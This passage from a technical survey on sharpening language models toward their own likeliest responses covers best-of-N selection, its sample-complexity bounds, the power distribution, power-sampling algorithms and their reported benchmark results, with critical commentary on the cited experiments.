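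Another of their experiments suggests that real training does more than this idealized account predicts. They sampled training data from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62% of the responses contained no extractable code, and many that started well turned into multilingual gibberish. Pass@1 still rose to 48.1%, so correct training examples are probably not the main source of the gain. The trained model did best at decoding temperatures of 0.8 to 1.1. If training and decoding temperatures simply multiplied, it would match the base model at 1.6 to 2.2. The flat results of the sweep don't suggest that the base model would reach about 48% at those temperatures. If it wouldn't, training departs from the perfect fit that the rule assumes.

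Smaller models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same competition, because it often wrote a block of code instead of giving a number. The two 30B models stayed within two points of their original scores.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) is less favorable to unfiltered data. It reports that training on a model's own generations can hurt performance, whereas training only on solutions that the model has verified itself improved performance in several domains. The two results are compatible because the effect of unfiltered training depends heavily on the decoding settings and on what one measures. Anyone who skips filtering should at least test the trained model outside the domain of the training prompts.

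### Keeping the likeliest of N responses

Huang, Block and colleagues analyze a method with explicit selection, which they call SFT-Sharpening (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). It has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_n$.
2. For each prompt, sample $N$ responses from the base model at temperature 1.
3. Score each response by its log-probability under the base model and keep the highest, $y_i^{\text{BoN}}$.
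4. Fine-tune on the $n$ kept responses, which means maximizing $\sum_i\log\pi(y_i^{\text{BoN}}\mid x_i)$.

Any self-reward can replace log-probability in the third step, although the paper's theorems are about log-probability. The second and third steps together are best-of-N sampling, which can also test a self-reward before training. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate that procedure in a single sample.

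In the three-response example, A is selected whenever it appears among the $N$ samples, which happens with probability $1-0.6^N$. With four samples, a perfectly fitted model would raise A's probability from 0.4 to about 0.87 and lower B's and C's from 0.3 to about 0.065 each.

Lowering the temperature instead makes A less likely, because temperature acts on one token at a time. B and C share a first token with probability 0.6, and A's first token has probability 0.4. At temperature 0.5, these probabilities become $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2)=0.69$ and 0.31. Training on low-temperature samples would therefore move this model away from A, its top response, while training on the most likely of several complete responses would move it closer.

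The trained model doesn't have to produce the top response every time, because greedy decoding finds it once its probability is above 1/2. In the example, two samples per prompt are enough to pass that threshold, since $1-0.6^2=0.64$. Greedy decoding would then return A instead of the original model's B or C.

### How many samples the method needs

The cost depends mainly on how often the base model produces its top response. If that probability is $p$, then $N$ samples include the top response with probability $1-(1-p)^N$:

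| Probability of top response | Samples for a chance above 50% | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 |

For small $p$, the number of samples is roughly proportional to $1/p$. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore summarize the difficulty of a set of prompts by the coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

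the average over prompts of one divided by the top response's probability. A few difficult prompts can dominate this average. If the top response has probability 0.4 on 99% of prompts and 0.0001 on the remaining 1%, the coefficient is about 102, compared with 2.5 if all prompts were of the easy kind.

The upper bound on the method's error has two parts, which are easiest to see in the form that Huang, Block and colleagues gave in December 2024. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that fine-tuning could produce, and let $N=N^\star\log(2/\delta)$ for some number $N^\star$. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$ over the sampled data,

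$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\rho)}{\delta\, n}+\frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N^\star},$$

where $\lesssim$ means "at most a constant times". The left side is the share of prompts on which the trained model $\hat\pi$ fails to put more than $1-\delta$ of its probability on the top response.

The $C_{\text{cov}}/N^\star$ term covers prompts where sampling may miss the top response. If the top response has probability $p\ge 1/N^\star$, all $N$ samples miss it with probability at most $e^{-pN}\le\delta/2$. The other prompts have $1/p>N^\star$. Since $1/p$ averages $C_{\text{cov}}$ over all prompts, these make up a fraction of at most $C_{\text{cov}}/N^\star$. The other term is the ordinary error in learning to imitate the selected responses from only $n$ examples, and it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible models.

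To bring the share of failures down to $\epsilon$, one needs $n$ of order $\log(|\Pi|/\rho)/(\delta\epsilon)$ prompts and $N$ of order $C_{\text{cov}}\log(2/\delta)/\epsilon$ responses to each. The total number of responses is then

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The ICLR 2025 version states the theorem differently but gives the same total. The factor $1/\delta$ matters little in practice, because greedy decoding only requires $\delta$ to be slightly below 1/2.

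This guarantee assumes that fine-tuning finds the best model in $\Pi$, that $\Pi$ contains a model that reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly, and that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Even then, the theorem guarantees only the top response, which may be wrong.

There is also a lower bound, which shows that no method of this general type can do much better in the worst case. It applies to any algorithm that learns about the base model only by sampling the same number of responses to each prompt and reading off their probabilities. For some set of models whose coverage coefficients are at most of order $C$, any such algorithm that puts more than half its probability on the top response for a share $1-\epsilon$ of prompts needs at least

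$$m\gtrsim\frac{C\,\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1+\log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

responses. For fixed $\delta$, this matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors.

The proof uses a set of prompts that are mostly trivial, with a fraction of order $\epsilon$ that are hard. Each hard prompt has about $C/\epsilon$ possible responses, one of which is about twice as likely as any other. Because hard prompts are rare, the coverage coefficient is only about $C$. Finding the most likely response to a hard prompt takes on the order of $C/\epsilon$ samples, but only a fraction of order $\epsilon$ of all samples go to hard prompts, so the total must be on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$.

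This is a worst-case result, so better methods may exist for more favorable sets of models. For example, deliberate exploration can avoid the dependence on the coverage coefficient under other assumptions. The result also doesn't cover methods that use the model's internals, including greedy decoding, which needs the probabilities of tokens that were never sampled.

### Sampling more on difficult prompts

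A fixed $N$ wastes samples on easy prompts. Suppose the top response has probability 0.01 on every prompt, so $C_{\text{cov}}=100$, and take $\delta=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.05$. About 161 samples per prompt bring the chance of missing the top response below $\delta/2$. The general bound is about 3,200 samples per prompt, because it also covers cases where a few prompts are much harder than the rest.

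Huang, Block and colleagues propose an adaptive version that decides separately for each prompt when to stop. After $k$ samples, it checks whether

$$k\cdot\max_{j\le k}\pi_{\text{base}}(y_j\mid x)\;\ge\;\ln(2/\delta),$$

and stops if so. With $\delta=0.4$ the right side is about 1.61. If the top response has probability 0.4 and has already appeared, sampling stops after 5 responses, while with probability 0.01 it continues to 161. The rule can't stop too early. The best response so far is never more likely than the true top response, so the threshold always requires at least as many samples as the top response's real probability would.

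The average number of samples per prompt is then of order $C_{\text{cov}}\log(1/\delta)$, with no factor of $1/\epsilon$, and the total becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[m]=O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon}\right).$$

At $\epsilon=0.05$, removing one factor of $1/\epsilon$ could cut the number of samples about twentyfold. A lower bound for adaptive algorithms shows that the resulting dependence on $\epsilon$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors. When several responses are equally likely, the adaptive version needs more samples because its stopping rule uses the probability of only one of them.

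Applying the adaptive rule takes little extra compute, since it only uses probabilities that the model has already computed. In practice, it would need a cap on the number of samples, because it could keep sampling for a very long time on a prompt with no likely response.

### Whether the top response is within reach

The coverage coefficient can be very large for long responses. Even if the top response had 200 tokens with probability 0.95 each, it would take about 85,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and the chance with 50 samples would be less than 0.2%.

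Huang, Block and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that the coefficient may be small in ordinary language tasks because models usually produce a desirable response given enough samples. In their own test, at least one of 50 responses was correct almost every time. But a small coefficient requires a single response to be likely, which the test doesn't show. A model can word correct answers in a huge number of ways, so it can have good coverage of them even if each particular response is unlikely.

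They also prove versions of their theorems for a weaker target, under which any response is acceptable if its probability is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times that of the top response. The coverage coefficient then uses the combined probability of all acceptable responses. This can help a lot when many responses are nearly as likely as the top one, but it helps less when the top response is clearly the likeliest and still rare. With $N=50$ on long answers, the method is probably better described as teaching the model to imitate the likeliest of 50 samples than as teaching it the top response.

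Selecting by majority vote should need far fewer samples, because many responses share each final answer. This may partly explain why 32 samples per question were enough for the large gains on grade-school mathematics in the 2022 PaLM experiment.

Coverage also explains why the theorem does not contradict the fact that finding the top response is NP-hard in the worst case. In the max-cut construction behind that proof, 50 coin flips determine each division of a 50-node network, so no response has probability above $2^{-50}$. The coverage coefficient is therefore over $10^{15}$, and the sampling bound, though still valid, requires an impossible number of samples. The theorem gives an efficient method only where the top response is already reasonably common.

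Even if sampling finds the top responses, the model may be unable to learn them. Huang, Block and colleagues construct a small example with two-token responses. The base model is equally likely to start with token 1 or token 2. After token 2, the next token is almost certain, so one response starting with token 2 is the most likely overall, with probability close to 1/2. But the model represents the two starting tokens identically, so no setting of its parameters can make one more likely than the other. The probability of the top response can therefore never exceed 1/2. Large neural networks are much more flexible than this model, so the example only shows that the assumption about $\Pi$ can fail. Best-of-N on the base model avoids this problem because it doesn't require the model to learn anything.

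### Results from training

Huang, Block and colleagues tried SFT-Sharpening on four combinations of model and task, chosen because best-of-N had looked particularly promising there. They sampled 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1, kept the likeliest, and trained with low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. They then sampled from the trained model at temperature 1 and compared it with greedy decoding from the base model. The table gives averages over three random seeds, and both versions of the paper have the same training figures. The last column gives the lift from best-of-50 without training, from their separate inference-time test:

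| Model and task | Accuracy lift after training (%) | Log-likelihood lift after training | Accuracy lift from best-of-50 alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini, MATH | 19.24 ± 2.41 | 48.33 ± 0.17 | 9.9 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, GSM8K | 1.82 ± 0.64 | 1.49 ± 0.55 | 4.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, ProntoQA | 12.46 ± 1.08 | 5.64 ± 0.01 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 8.88 ± 5.55 | 5.71 ± 3.00 | 26.1 |

The accuracy lifts are relative, so a 10% lift would take a model from 50% to 55%. In the inference-time test, greedy decoding on MATH scored 67.6% with Phi3.5-Mini and 23.0% with Mistral-7B. If those baselines also apply here, the lifts are about 13 percentage points for Phi3.5-Mini and about 2 for Mistral-7B.

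All four results are positive, which is encouraging because a single random sample from the trained model beat greedy decoding. Log-likelihoods under the base model also rose in all four cases, as expected if training moved the model toward responses that the base model scores highly. Shorter responses would also raise the log-likelihoods, so the increase of 48 on MATH may partly reflect a change in length.

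The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because Huang, Block and colleagues tried several training settings for each combination and reported the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) from any point in training. Picking the highest of many noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if the model hasn't improved. This matters most for GSM8K, where the gain is small and accuracy was noisy throughout training. They also found log-likelihood a less useful guide to accuracy on GSM8K than on the other tasks.

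Mistral-7B's result is uncertain for a different reason. The model's performance dropped sharply at the start of training, and it spent about 90% of the training steps recovering. The paper suggests that poorly tuned training settings may be the cause. The lift was 8.88 with an error of 5.55 over three runs, which is not enough to establish that the method helped this model.

It is also unclear how well the gains carry over to new prompts, because the paper describes accuracy "on the dataset" without saying whether the evaluation prompts were separate from the training prompts. Comparing the first and last columns of the table suggests that training beat best-of-50 on MATH and ProntoQA for Phi3.5-Mini, but the paper says that the trained model did not fully reach best-of-N performance. The two experiments evidently used different examples or settings, so these figures can't be used to calculate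 how much of the best-of-N gain the trained model kept.

The best evidence that selection itself helped comes from varying $N$. For Phi3.5-Mini on MATH, Huang, Block and colleagues built training sets from the most likely of 10, 25 or 50 responses per prompt. Larger values of $N$ gave modestly higher log-likelihood and accuracy, as the theory predicts. A repeat of the experiment should include a control trained on one random response per prompt, with the same search over settings and checkpoints, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of reporting the best run. It should also choose the checkpoint using prompts excluded from the final evaluation.

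## Training toward the model's own likelihood, and the power distribution

Fine-tuning on the likeliest of $N$ samples uses the score only to rank responses, so it ignores how much likelier one response is than another. The KL-penalized objective from reinforcement learning instead optimizes the score directly. When the score is the model's own log-probability, the exact solution is the base model's distribution with each response's probability raised to a power and rescaled. Researchers have tried training models toward this distribution and sampling from it without training.

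### From log-probability to a power

The general solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With the log-probability as the reward, this factor is $\exp(\log\pi_{\text{base}}/\beta)=\pi_{\text{base}}^{1/\beta}$, so the optimum is

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{Z_\alpha(x)},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{1}{\beta},$$

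where $Z_\alpha(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the power distribution. A KL coefficient of 1 gives an exponent of 2, and a coefficient of 1/3 gives an exponent of 4. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, $\alpha$ grows without limit and all the probability moves to the top response. With a very large $\beta$, the exponent is close to 1 and the model barely changes.

The exponent depends only on the size of the reward relative to $\beta$. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) multiplies the log-probability by $\beta(\alpha-1)$, so the exponent is $\alpha$ for every value of $\beta$. Reinforcement learning on this reward is then the same as minimizing $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$, the model's divergence from the power distribution.

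In the three-response example, A has probability 0.4 and gives the answer 15, while B and C have probability 0.3 each and both give 12. The table shows what happens to A under the power distribution, and what happens if one lowers the sampling temperature to $1/\alpha$ instead:

| Exponent α | KL coefficient β | A under the power distribution | Answer 12 under the power distribution | A at token temperature 1/α |
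|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infinite | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

A's probability passes 1/2 at an exponent of about 2.4, and from there on greedy decoding returns it.

The exponent also magnifies the bias toward short responses. In the earlier comparison, a 20-token response was over 300 times as likely as a 200-token one. At an exponent of 4, it is over 10 billion times as likely.

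### Why lowering the temperature does something else

It is easy to assume that sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$ draws from the power distribution, since both raise probabilities to the power $\alpha$. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that it doesn't. Suppose the model has written part of a response and is choosing the next token $v$. Under each method, the weight on $v$ is

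$$\text{power: }\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \text{temperature: }\Big(\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\Big)^{\alpha},$$

where both sums run over the complete responses that begin with the text so far followed by $v$. The power distribution raises each complete response to the power and then adds. Temperature adds first, so it can't distinguish one likely continuation from many unlikely ones with the same total.

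In the example, the first token X leads to B or C, and the first token Y leads only to A. With $\alpha=2$, the power distribution gives X a weight of $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$ and Y a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$, so A has probability $0.16/0.34=0.47$. Temperature instead squares X's combined probability of 0.6, which is why A gets only 0.31.

The power weight on a token is its temperature weight multiplied by a lookahead factor, the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{rest}\mid v)^\alpha$ over all possible continuations. This factor is 1 when the continuation is certain and shrinks as probability spreads over more continuations. With $n$ equally likely continuations, it is $n^{1-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 4$, a token with a single continuation can outweigh a token that is almost 8 times as likely but has 16 equally likely continuations.

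Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, because some tokens are likely when the model samples them but commit it to a poor line of argument. However, a token can also have many continuations because there are many good ways to word the rest. In the example, the power distribution takes probability away from the answer 12 only because the model can reach it in two ways. If 12 is correct, lowering the temperature would have been better.

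### Fitting score differences with DPO

Huang, Block and colleagues call the direct approach RLHF-Sharpening, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no human feedback is involved. Their first version adapts DPO. It draws pairs of responses $y$ and $y'$ from the base model, one pair per prompt, and minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y,y')}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}\right)^{2}.$$

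The first two terms give the difference in DPO's implicit reward, and the last is the actual difference in log-probability. This loss uses the size of that difference, whereas ordinary DPO uses only which response won. The loss is zero for every pair exactly when the model is the power distribution.

For example, the base model's odds of A against B are 4 to 3, so with $\beta=1$ the loss trains the model to multiply those odds by another 4/3. The new odds are 16 to 9, the same as under the power distribution with exponent 2.

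Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this method produces a sharpened model under four assumptions:

- The power distribution belongs to $\Pi$, the set of models that training could produce.
- For every model in $\Pi$, the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ over that model's own responses is at most $C_{\text{conc}}$.
- A similar average, which controls how extreme the log-probabilities can be, is at most $C_{\text{loss}}$.
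- On every prompt, the top response is at least $1+\gamma$ times as likely as any response that is not tied with it, where $\gamma>0$ is called the margin.

If one sets $\beta$ to a small enough multiple of $\gamma\delta\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ the trained model puts more than $1-\delta$ of its probability on the top response for all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. The number of responses this takes is

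$$m=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{conc}}\,\log^3(C_{\text{loss}}|\Pi|/\rho)}{\gamma^2\,\delta^2\,\epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithmic factors.

The margin matters because the closer two responses are in probability, the larger the exponent the power distribution needs to separate them. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and we want odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the likelier one. If that response starts out a third more likely than the other, an exponent of about 8 is enough. If it starts out 1% more likely, the exponent has to be about 220, so the model has to fit tiny differences in reward very accurately. Selection avoids this problem because once both responses are among the $N$ samples, the likelier one is selected however small its lead.

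Small margins are probably common in language, since two long responses can differ only in a comma or a synonym. The theorem also requires the margin to hold on every prompt, and halving the margin quadruples the number of responses needed.

The condition on $C_{\text{conc}}$ is also demanding. The power distribution itself satisfies it with a constant no larger than the coverage coefficient, but the theorem requires the bound to hold for every model in $\Pi$. A model that always gives a response with base probability one in a million has a ratio of a million, even if good training would never produce that model. Huang, Block and colleagues expect that a more cautious algorithm could remove this condition. They consider the condition on $C_{\text{loss}}$ fairly mild because it enters only through a logarithm. But $C_{\text{loss}}$ must be at least as large as the number of possible responses,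 whose logarithm grows in proportion to response length, and the guarantee contains the cube of that logarithm. For long responses, the guarantee is more useful for showing what the difficulty depends on than for planning a training run.

### Choosing between selection and direct optimization

Selection samples on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ responses per prompt for relatively few prompts, while the DPO method samples two responses per prompt for very many prompts. If the top response has probability 0.01, only about 2% of pairs contain it, so the DPO method has to learn mostly from comparisons between other responses and generalize across prompts.

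Selection is usually the better choice when the aim is the top response. It doesn't need a margin, it works with fewer prompts, and best-of-N can be used to check in advance whether the target is good. Direct optimization makes more sense when prompts are plentiful and the aim is a limited, adjustable amount of sharpening. The theorem requires a far smaller $\beta$ than people use for limited sharpening. With a margin of $\gamma=1/3$, $\delta=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the product $\gamma\delta\epsilon$ is 0.0067, which corresponds to an exponent of about 150, while experiments with the power distribution mostly use an exponent of 4.

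Direct optimization may also have an advantage over selection, because reinforcement learning methods can direct exploration toward responses that the base model rarely samples. Huang, Block and colleagues ran training experiments only with selection, so evidence on how direct optimization performs in practice comes from later work.

### Sampling the power distribution without training

One can calculate $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^\alpha$ for any given response, but not $Z_\alpha(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du get around this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution when one only knows the ratios between probabilities. It keeps a current response, proposes a change, and accepts or rejects the change at random. The acceptance probability is

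$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)^\alpha}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$

where $y$ is the current response, $y'$ is the proposed one and $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The unknown constant cancels.

If each proposal in the three-response example is a new sample from the base model and $\alpha=2$, the acceptance probability is the proposed response's base probability divided by the current response's, capped at 1. The sampler always accepts a move from B to A and accepts a move from A to B 75% of the time. In the long run, 47% of its steps are at A, which matches A's probability under the power distribution.

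For real responses, Karan and Du build up the text in blocks:

1. Extend the response by 192 tokens, sampling from the base model at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerate everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept or reject the new version using the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go on to the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

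They tested the method with $\alpha=4$ on three models and compared it with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. Here the reward was correctness on the MATH training problems. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, of which they used 198. The figures are percentages correct:

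| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
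| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling in all nine rows, which is good evidence that it helps. But most of the gain over ordinary sampling came from the lower temperature. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 points of the 25.2-point gain. The largest reported advantage over GRPO, about 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is mainly due to the GRPO run making the model worse at programming.

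Karan and Du also tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges general helpfulness. Power sampling beat low-temperature sampling with both Qwen models but did slightly worse with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct (17.65 against 18.15).

On MATH500, an exponent of 4 gave the best results, though accuracy was fairly stable for exponents above 2. Two regeneration steps per block added 3 to 4 points compared with none, and ten steps added at most another 3 to 4.

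The main drawback is the extra compute. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates $N_{\text{steps}}\,T/(4B)$ times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where $T$ is the response length and $B$ the block size. For their average response of 679 tokens, this is 8.84 times as many. The multiplier grows in proportion to length, so a 5,000-token response would take about 65 times as many tokens with the same settings.

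### Cheaper samplers

The steps of a Metropolis–Hastings chain must run one after another. Power-SMC (Azizi et al., 2026) instead uses sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many candidate responses in parallel. It samples each candidate at temperature $1/\alpha$ and gives it a weight to correct for the difference between temperature sampling and the power distribution. At each position, it multiplies the candidate's weight by $\sum_v\pi_h(v)^\alpha$, which is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it discards the low-weight ones and duplicates the others.

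In the three-response example with $\alpha=2$, sampling at temperature 1/2 produces A 31% of the time. After the first token X, the model gives B and C probability 0.5 each, so reweighting multiplies the weight of candidates that start with X by $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, while candidates that start with Y keep their full weight. This raises A's share to 47%, exactly its probability under the power distribution.

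*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested this sampler on 250 MATH500 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy was 66.8% with a single response and 79.2% with 16 candidates. Generating the candidates in parallel shortens the user's wait, but each query still requires as much computation as 16 responses.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the lookahead factor by generating short continuations of each candidate. The paper reports that this method takes about 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as standard decoding and is up to 10 times faster than Karan and Du's method.

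Other variants keep the Markov chain but try to make better use of its steps. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities to guide where to regenerate, instead of choosing the position uniformly at random. Regenerating from a point where the model is nearly certain often reproduces the same next few tokens, so using entropy should waste fewer steps. It requires no extra model calls, because the model has already computed the probabilities. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) runs one chain with a low exponent, which moves around freely, and another with a high exponent, which settles on likely responses. Periodic proposals to swap the chains' current responses can move the high-exponent chain away from a bad starting point.

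### Tests on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested Karan and Du's sampler on the much harder AIME competition problems. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, an exponent of 4, 16 blocks and ten steps per block, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. Ordinary sampling was at temperature 0.6, which is a stronger baseline than temperature 1. They averaged both sampling methods over eight runs and ran greedy decoding once:

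| Problems | Greedy decoding (%) | Ordinary sampling (%) | Power sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.33 | 9.58 | 13.75 |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.11 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

On AIME 2025, the number of correct responses rose from 23 to 33 out of 240, a gain that could come from as few as two problems. Greedy decoding got nearly the same score with a single response per problem. There was no gain on the larger set. With Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than both baselines on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

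Power sampling also left more responses unfinished. On AIME, the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. This is plausibly a side effect of rewarding likelihood. While a response is in progress, the sampler mostly compares versions of the same length, and repetitive text can easily be likelier than real reasoning. The chain may also have been further from its target distribution than in the original experiments, because the same 16 blocks and ten steps had to cover responses of up to 8,192 tokens.

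On the easier MATH500 problems, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling across three models. But these gains came from solving the same problems more reliably. Over eight runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

They also tried regenerating only at positions where a classifier predicts that a model trained with reinforcement learning would choose differently. The classifier uses features such as the base model's own confidence. This version scored 9.84% on the 120 AIME problems, compared with 10.00% for ordinary sampling. This is some evidence that better-chosen restart points won't make the method work on hard problems, though the experiment doesn't test the entropy-guided samplers.

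Talwar and colleagues question whether these samplers reach the power distribution at all. In their tests, as the exponent grew, Karan and Du's chain increasingly accepted almost any proposal with a higher likelihood and then got stuck. In a Power-SMC run with 64 candidates, the effective number of candidates (how many equally weighted ones would carry the same information) fell to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, the candidates shared only six distinct beginnings. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report a higher effective share of 56% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the severity may depend on the model or on when one measures it.

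If the samplers mainly pick out likely responses, simpler selection should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues compared Power-SMC with two such methods. One is ordinary best-of-N, applied to samples at temperature 1/4 and scored by average log-probability per token. The other keeps the 4 likeliest of 16 partial responses after every 64 tokens and duplicates them. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500 and then on GPQA, in percent:

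| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with duplication | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |

The paper concludes that best-of-N largely recreates the gains. On MATH500, this holds for the version with duplication, which comes within a point of Power-SMC for every model. But that version is clearly worse on GPQA, and ordinary best-of-N trails Power-SMC by about 3 points on MATH500 for two of the three models. No simple method matched Power-SMC everywhere, although Power-SMC barely beat low-temperature sampling on GPQA.

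Power sampling can also make majority voting less accurate, even when it raises the total probability of correct responses, as Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 55% of the time, so that a vote gets both right. If sharpening changes these rates to 95% and 40%, the average rises from 55% to 67.5%, but the vote may now get only one right. Their remedy adjusts the sharpening for each problem and limits how much it suppresses moderately likely responses. Because better single responses may not improve a vote over many samples, it makes sense to test the vote itself.

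### Training the distribution into the model

A sampler has to repeat its search for every query, but training can do the search once in advance. According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, Tomihari and Sato (2026) show that the power distribution is both the target of power sampling and the optimum of KL-penalized training with the model's own log-probability as the reward. They then propose power self-distillation, which fine-tunes the model on responses from a power sampler. The trained model matched or exceeded power sampling while using much less compute per query.

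Talwar and colleagues trained toward the power distribution with a reinforcement learning method called Power-RLOO. It samples responses from the model being trained and updates the model to reduce $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\alpha)$. The model always generates at temperature $1/\alpha$, so it only has to learn the lookahead factor that temperature leaves out. They raised the exponent $\alpha$ in stages from 1.5 to 4.

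The results varied a lot between models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 75.4% with low-temperature sampling to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA, outperforming all of the samplers. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct gained about 2 points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA. Qwen2.5-7B-Base collapsed into very short responses, and Talwar and colleagues report no score for it.

The collapse follows from the length bias in the power distribution, and Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers avoid it only because they don't converge. Karan and Du's results fit this explanation. The exact power distribution should favor shorter responses, but their power samples averaged 679 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for the base model. Getting closer to the target therefore doesn't always help, and response length is worth tracking when training toward it. A smaller exponent may also be safer.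 With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an exponent of 1.5 raised the share of MATH500 problems solved at least once in many attempts, while larger exponents lowered it.

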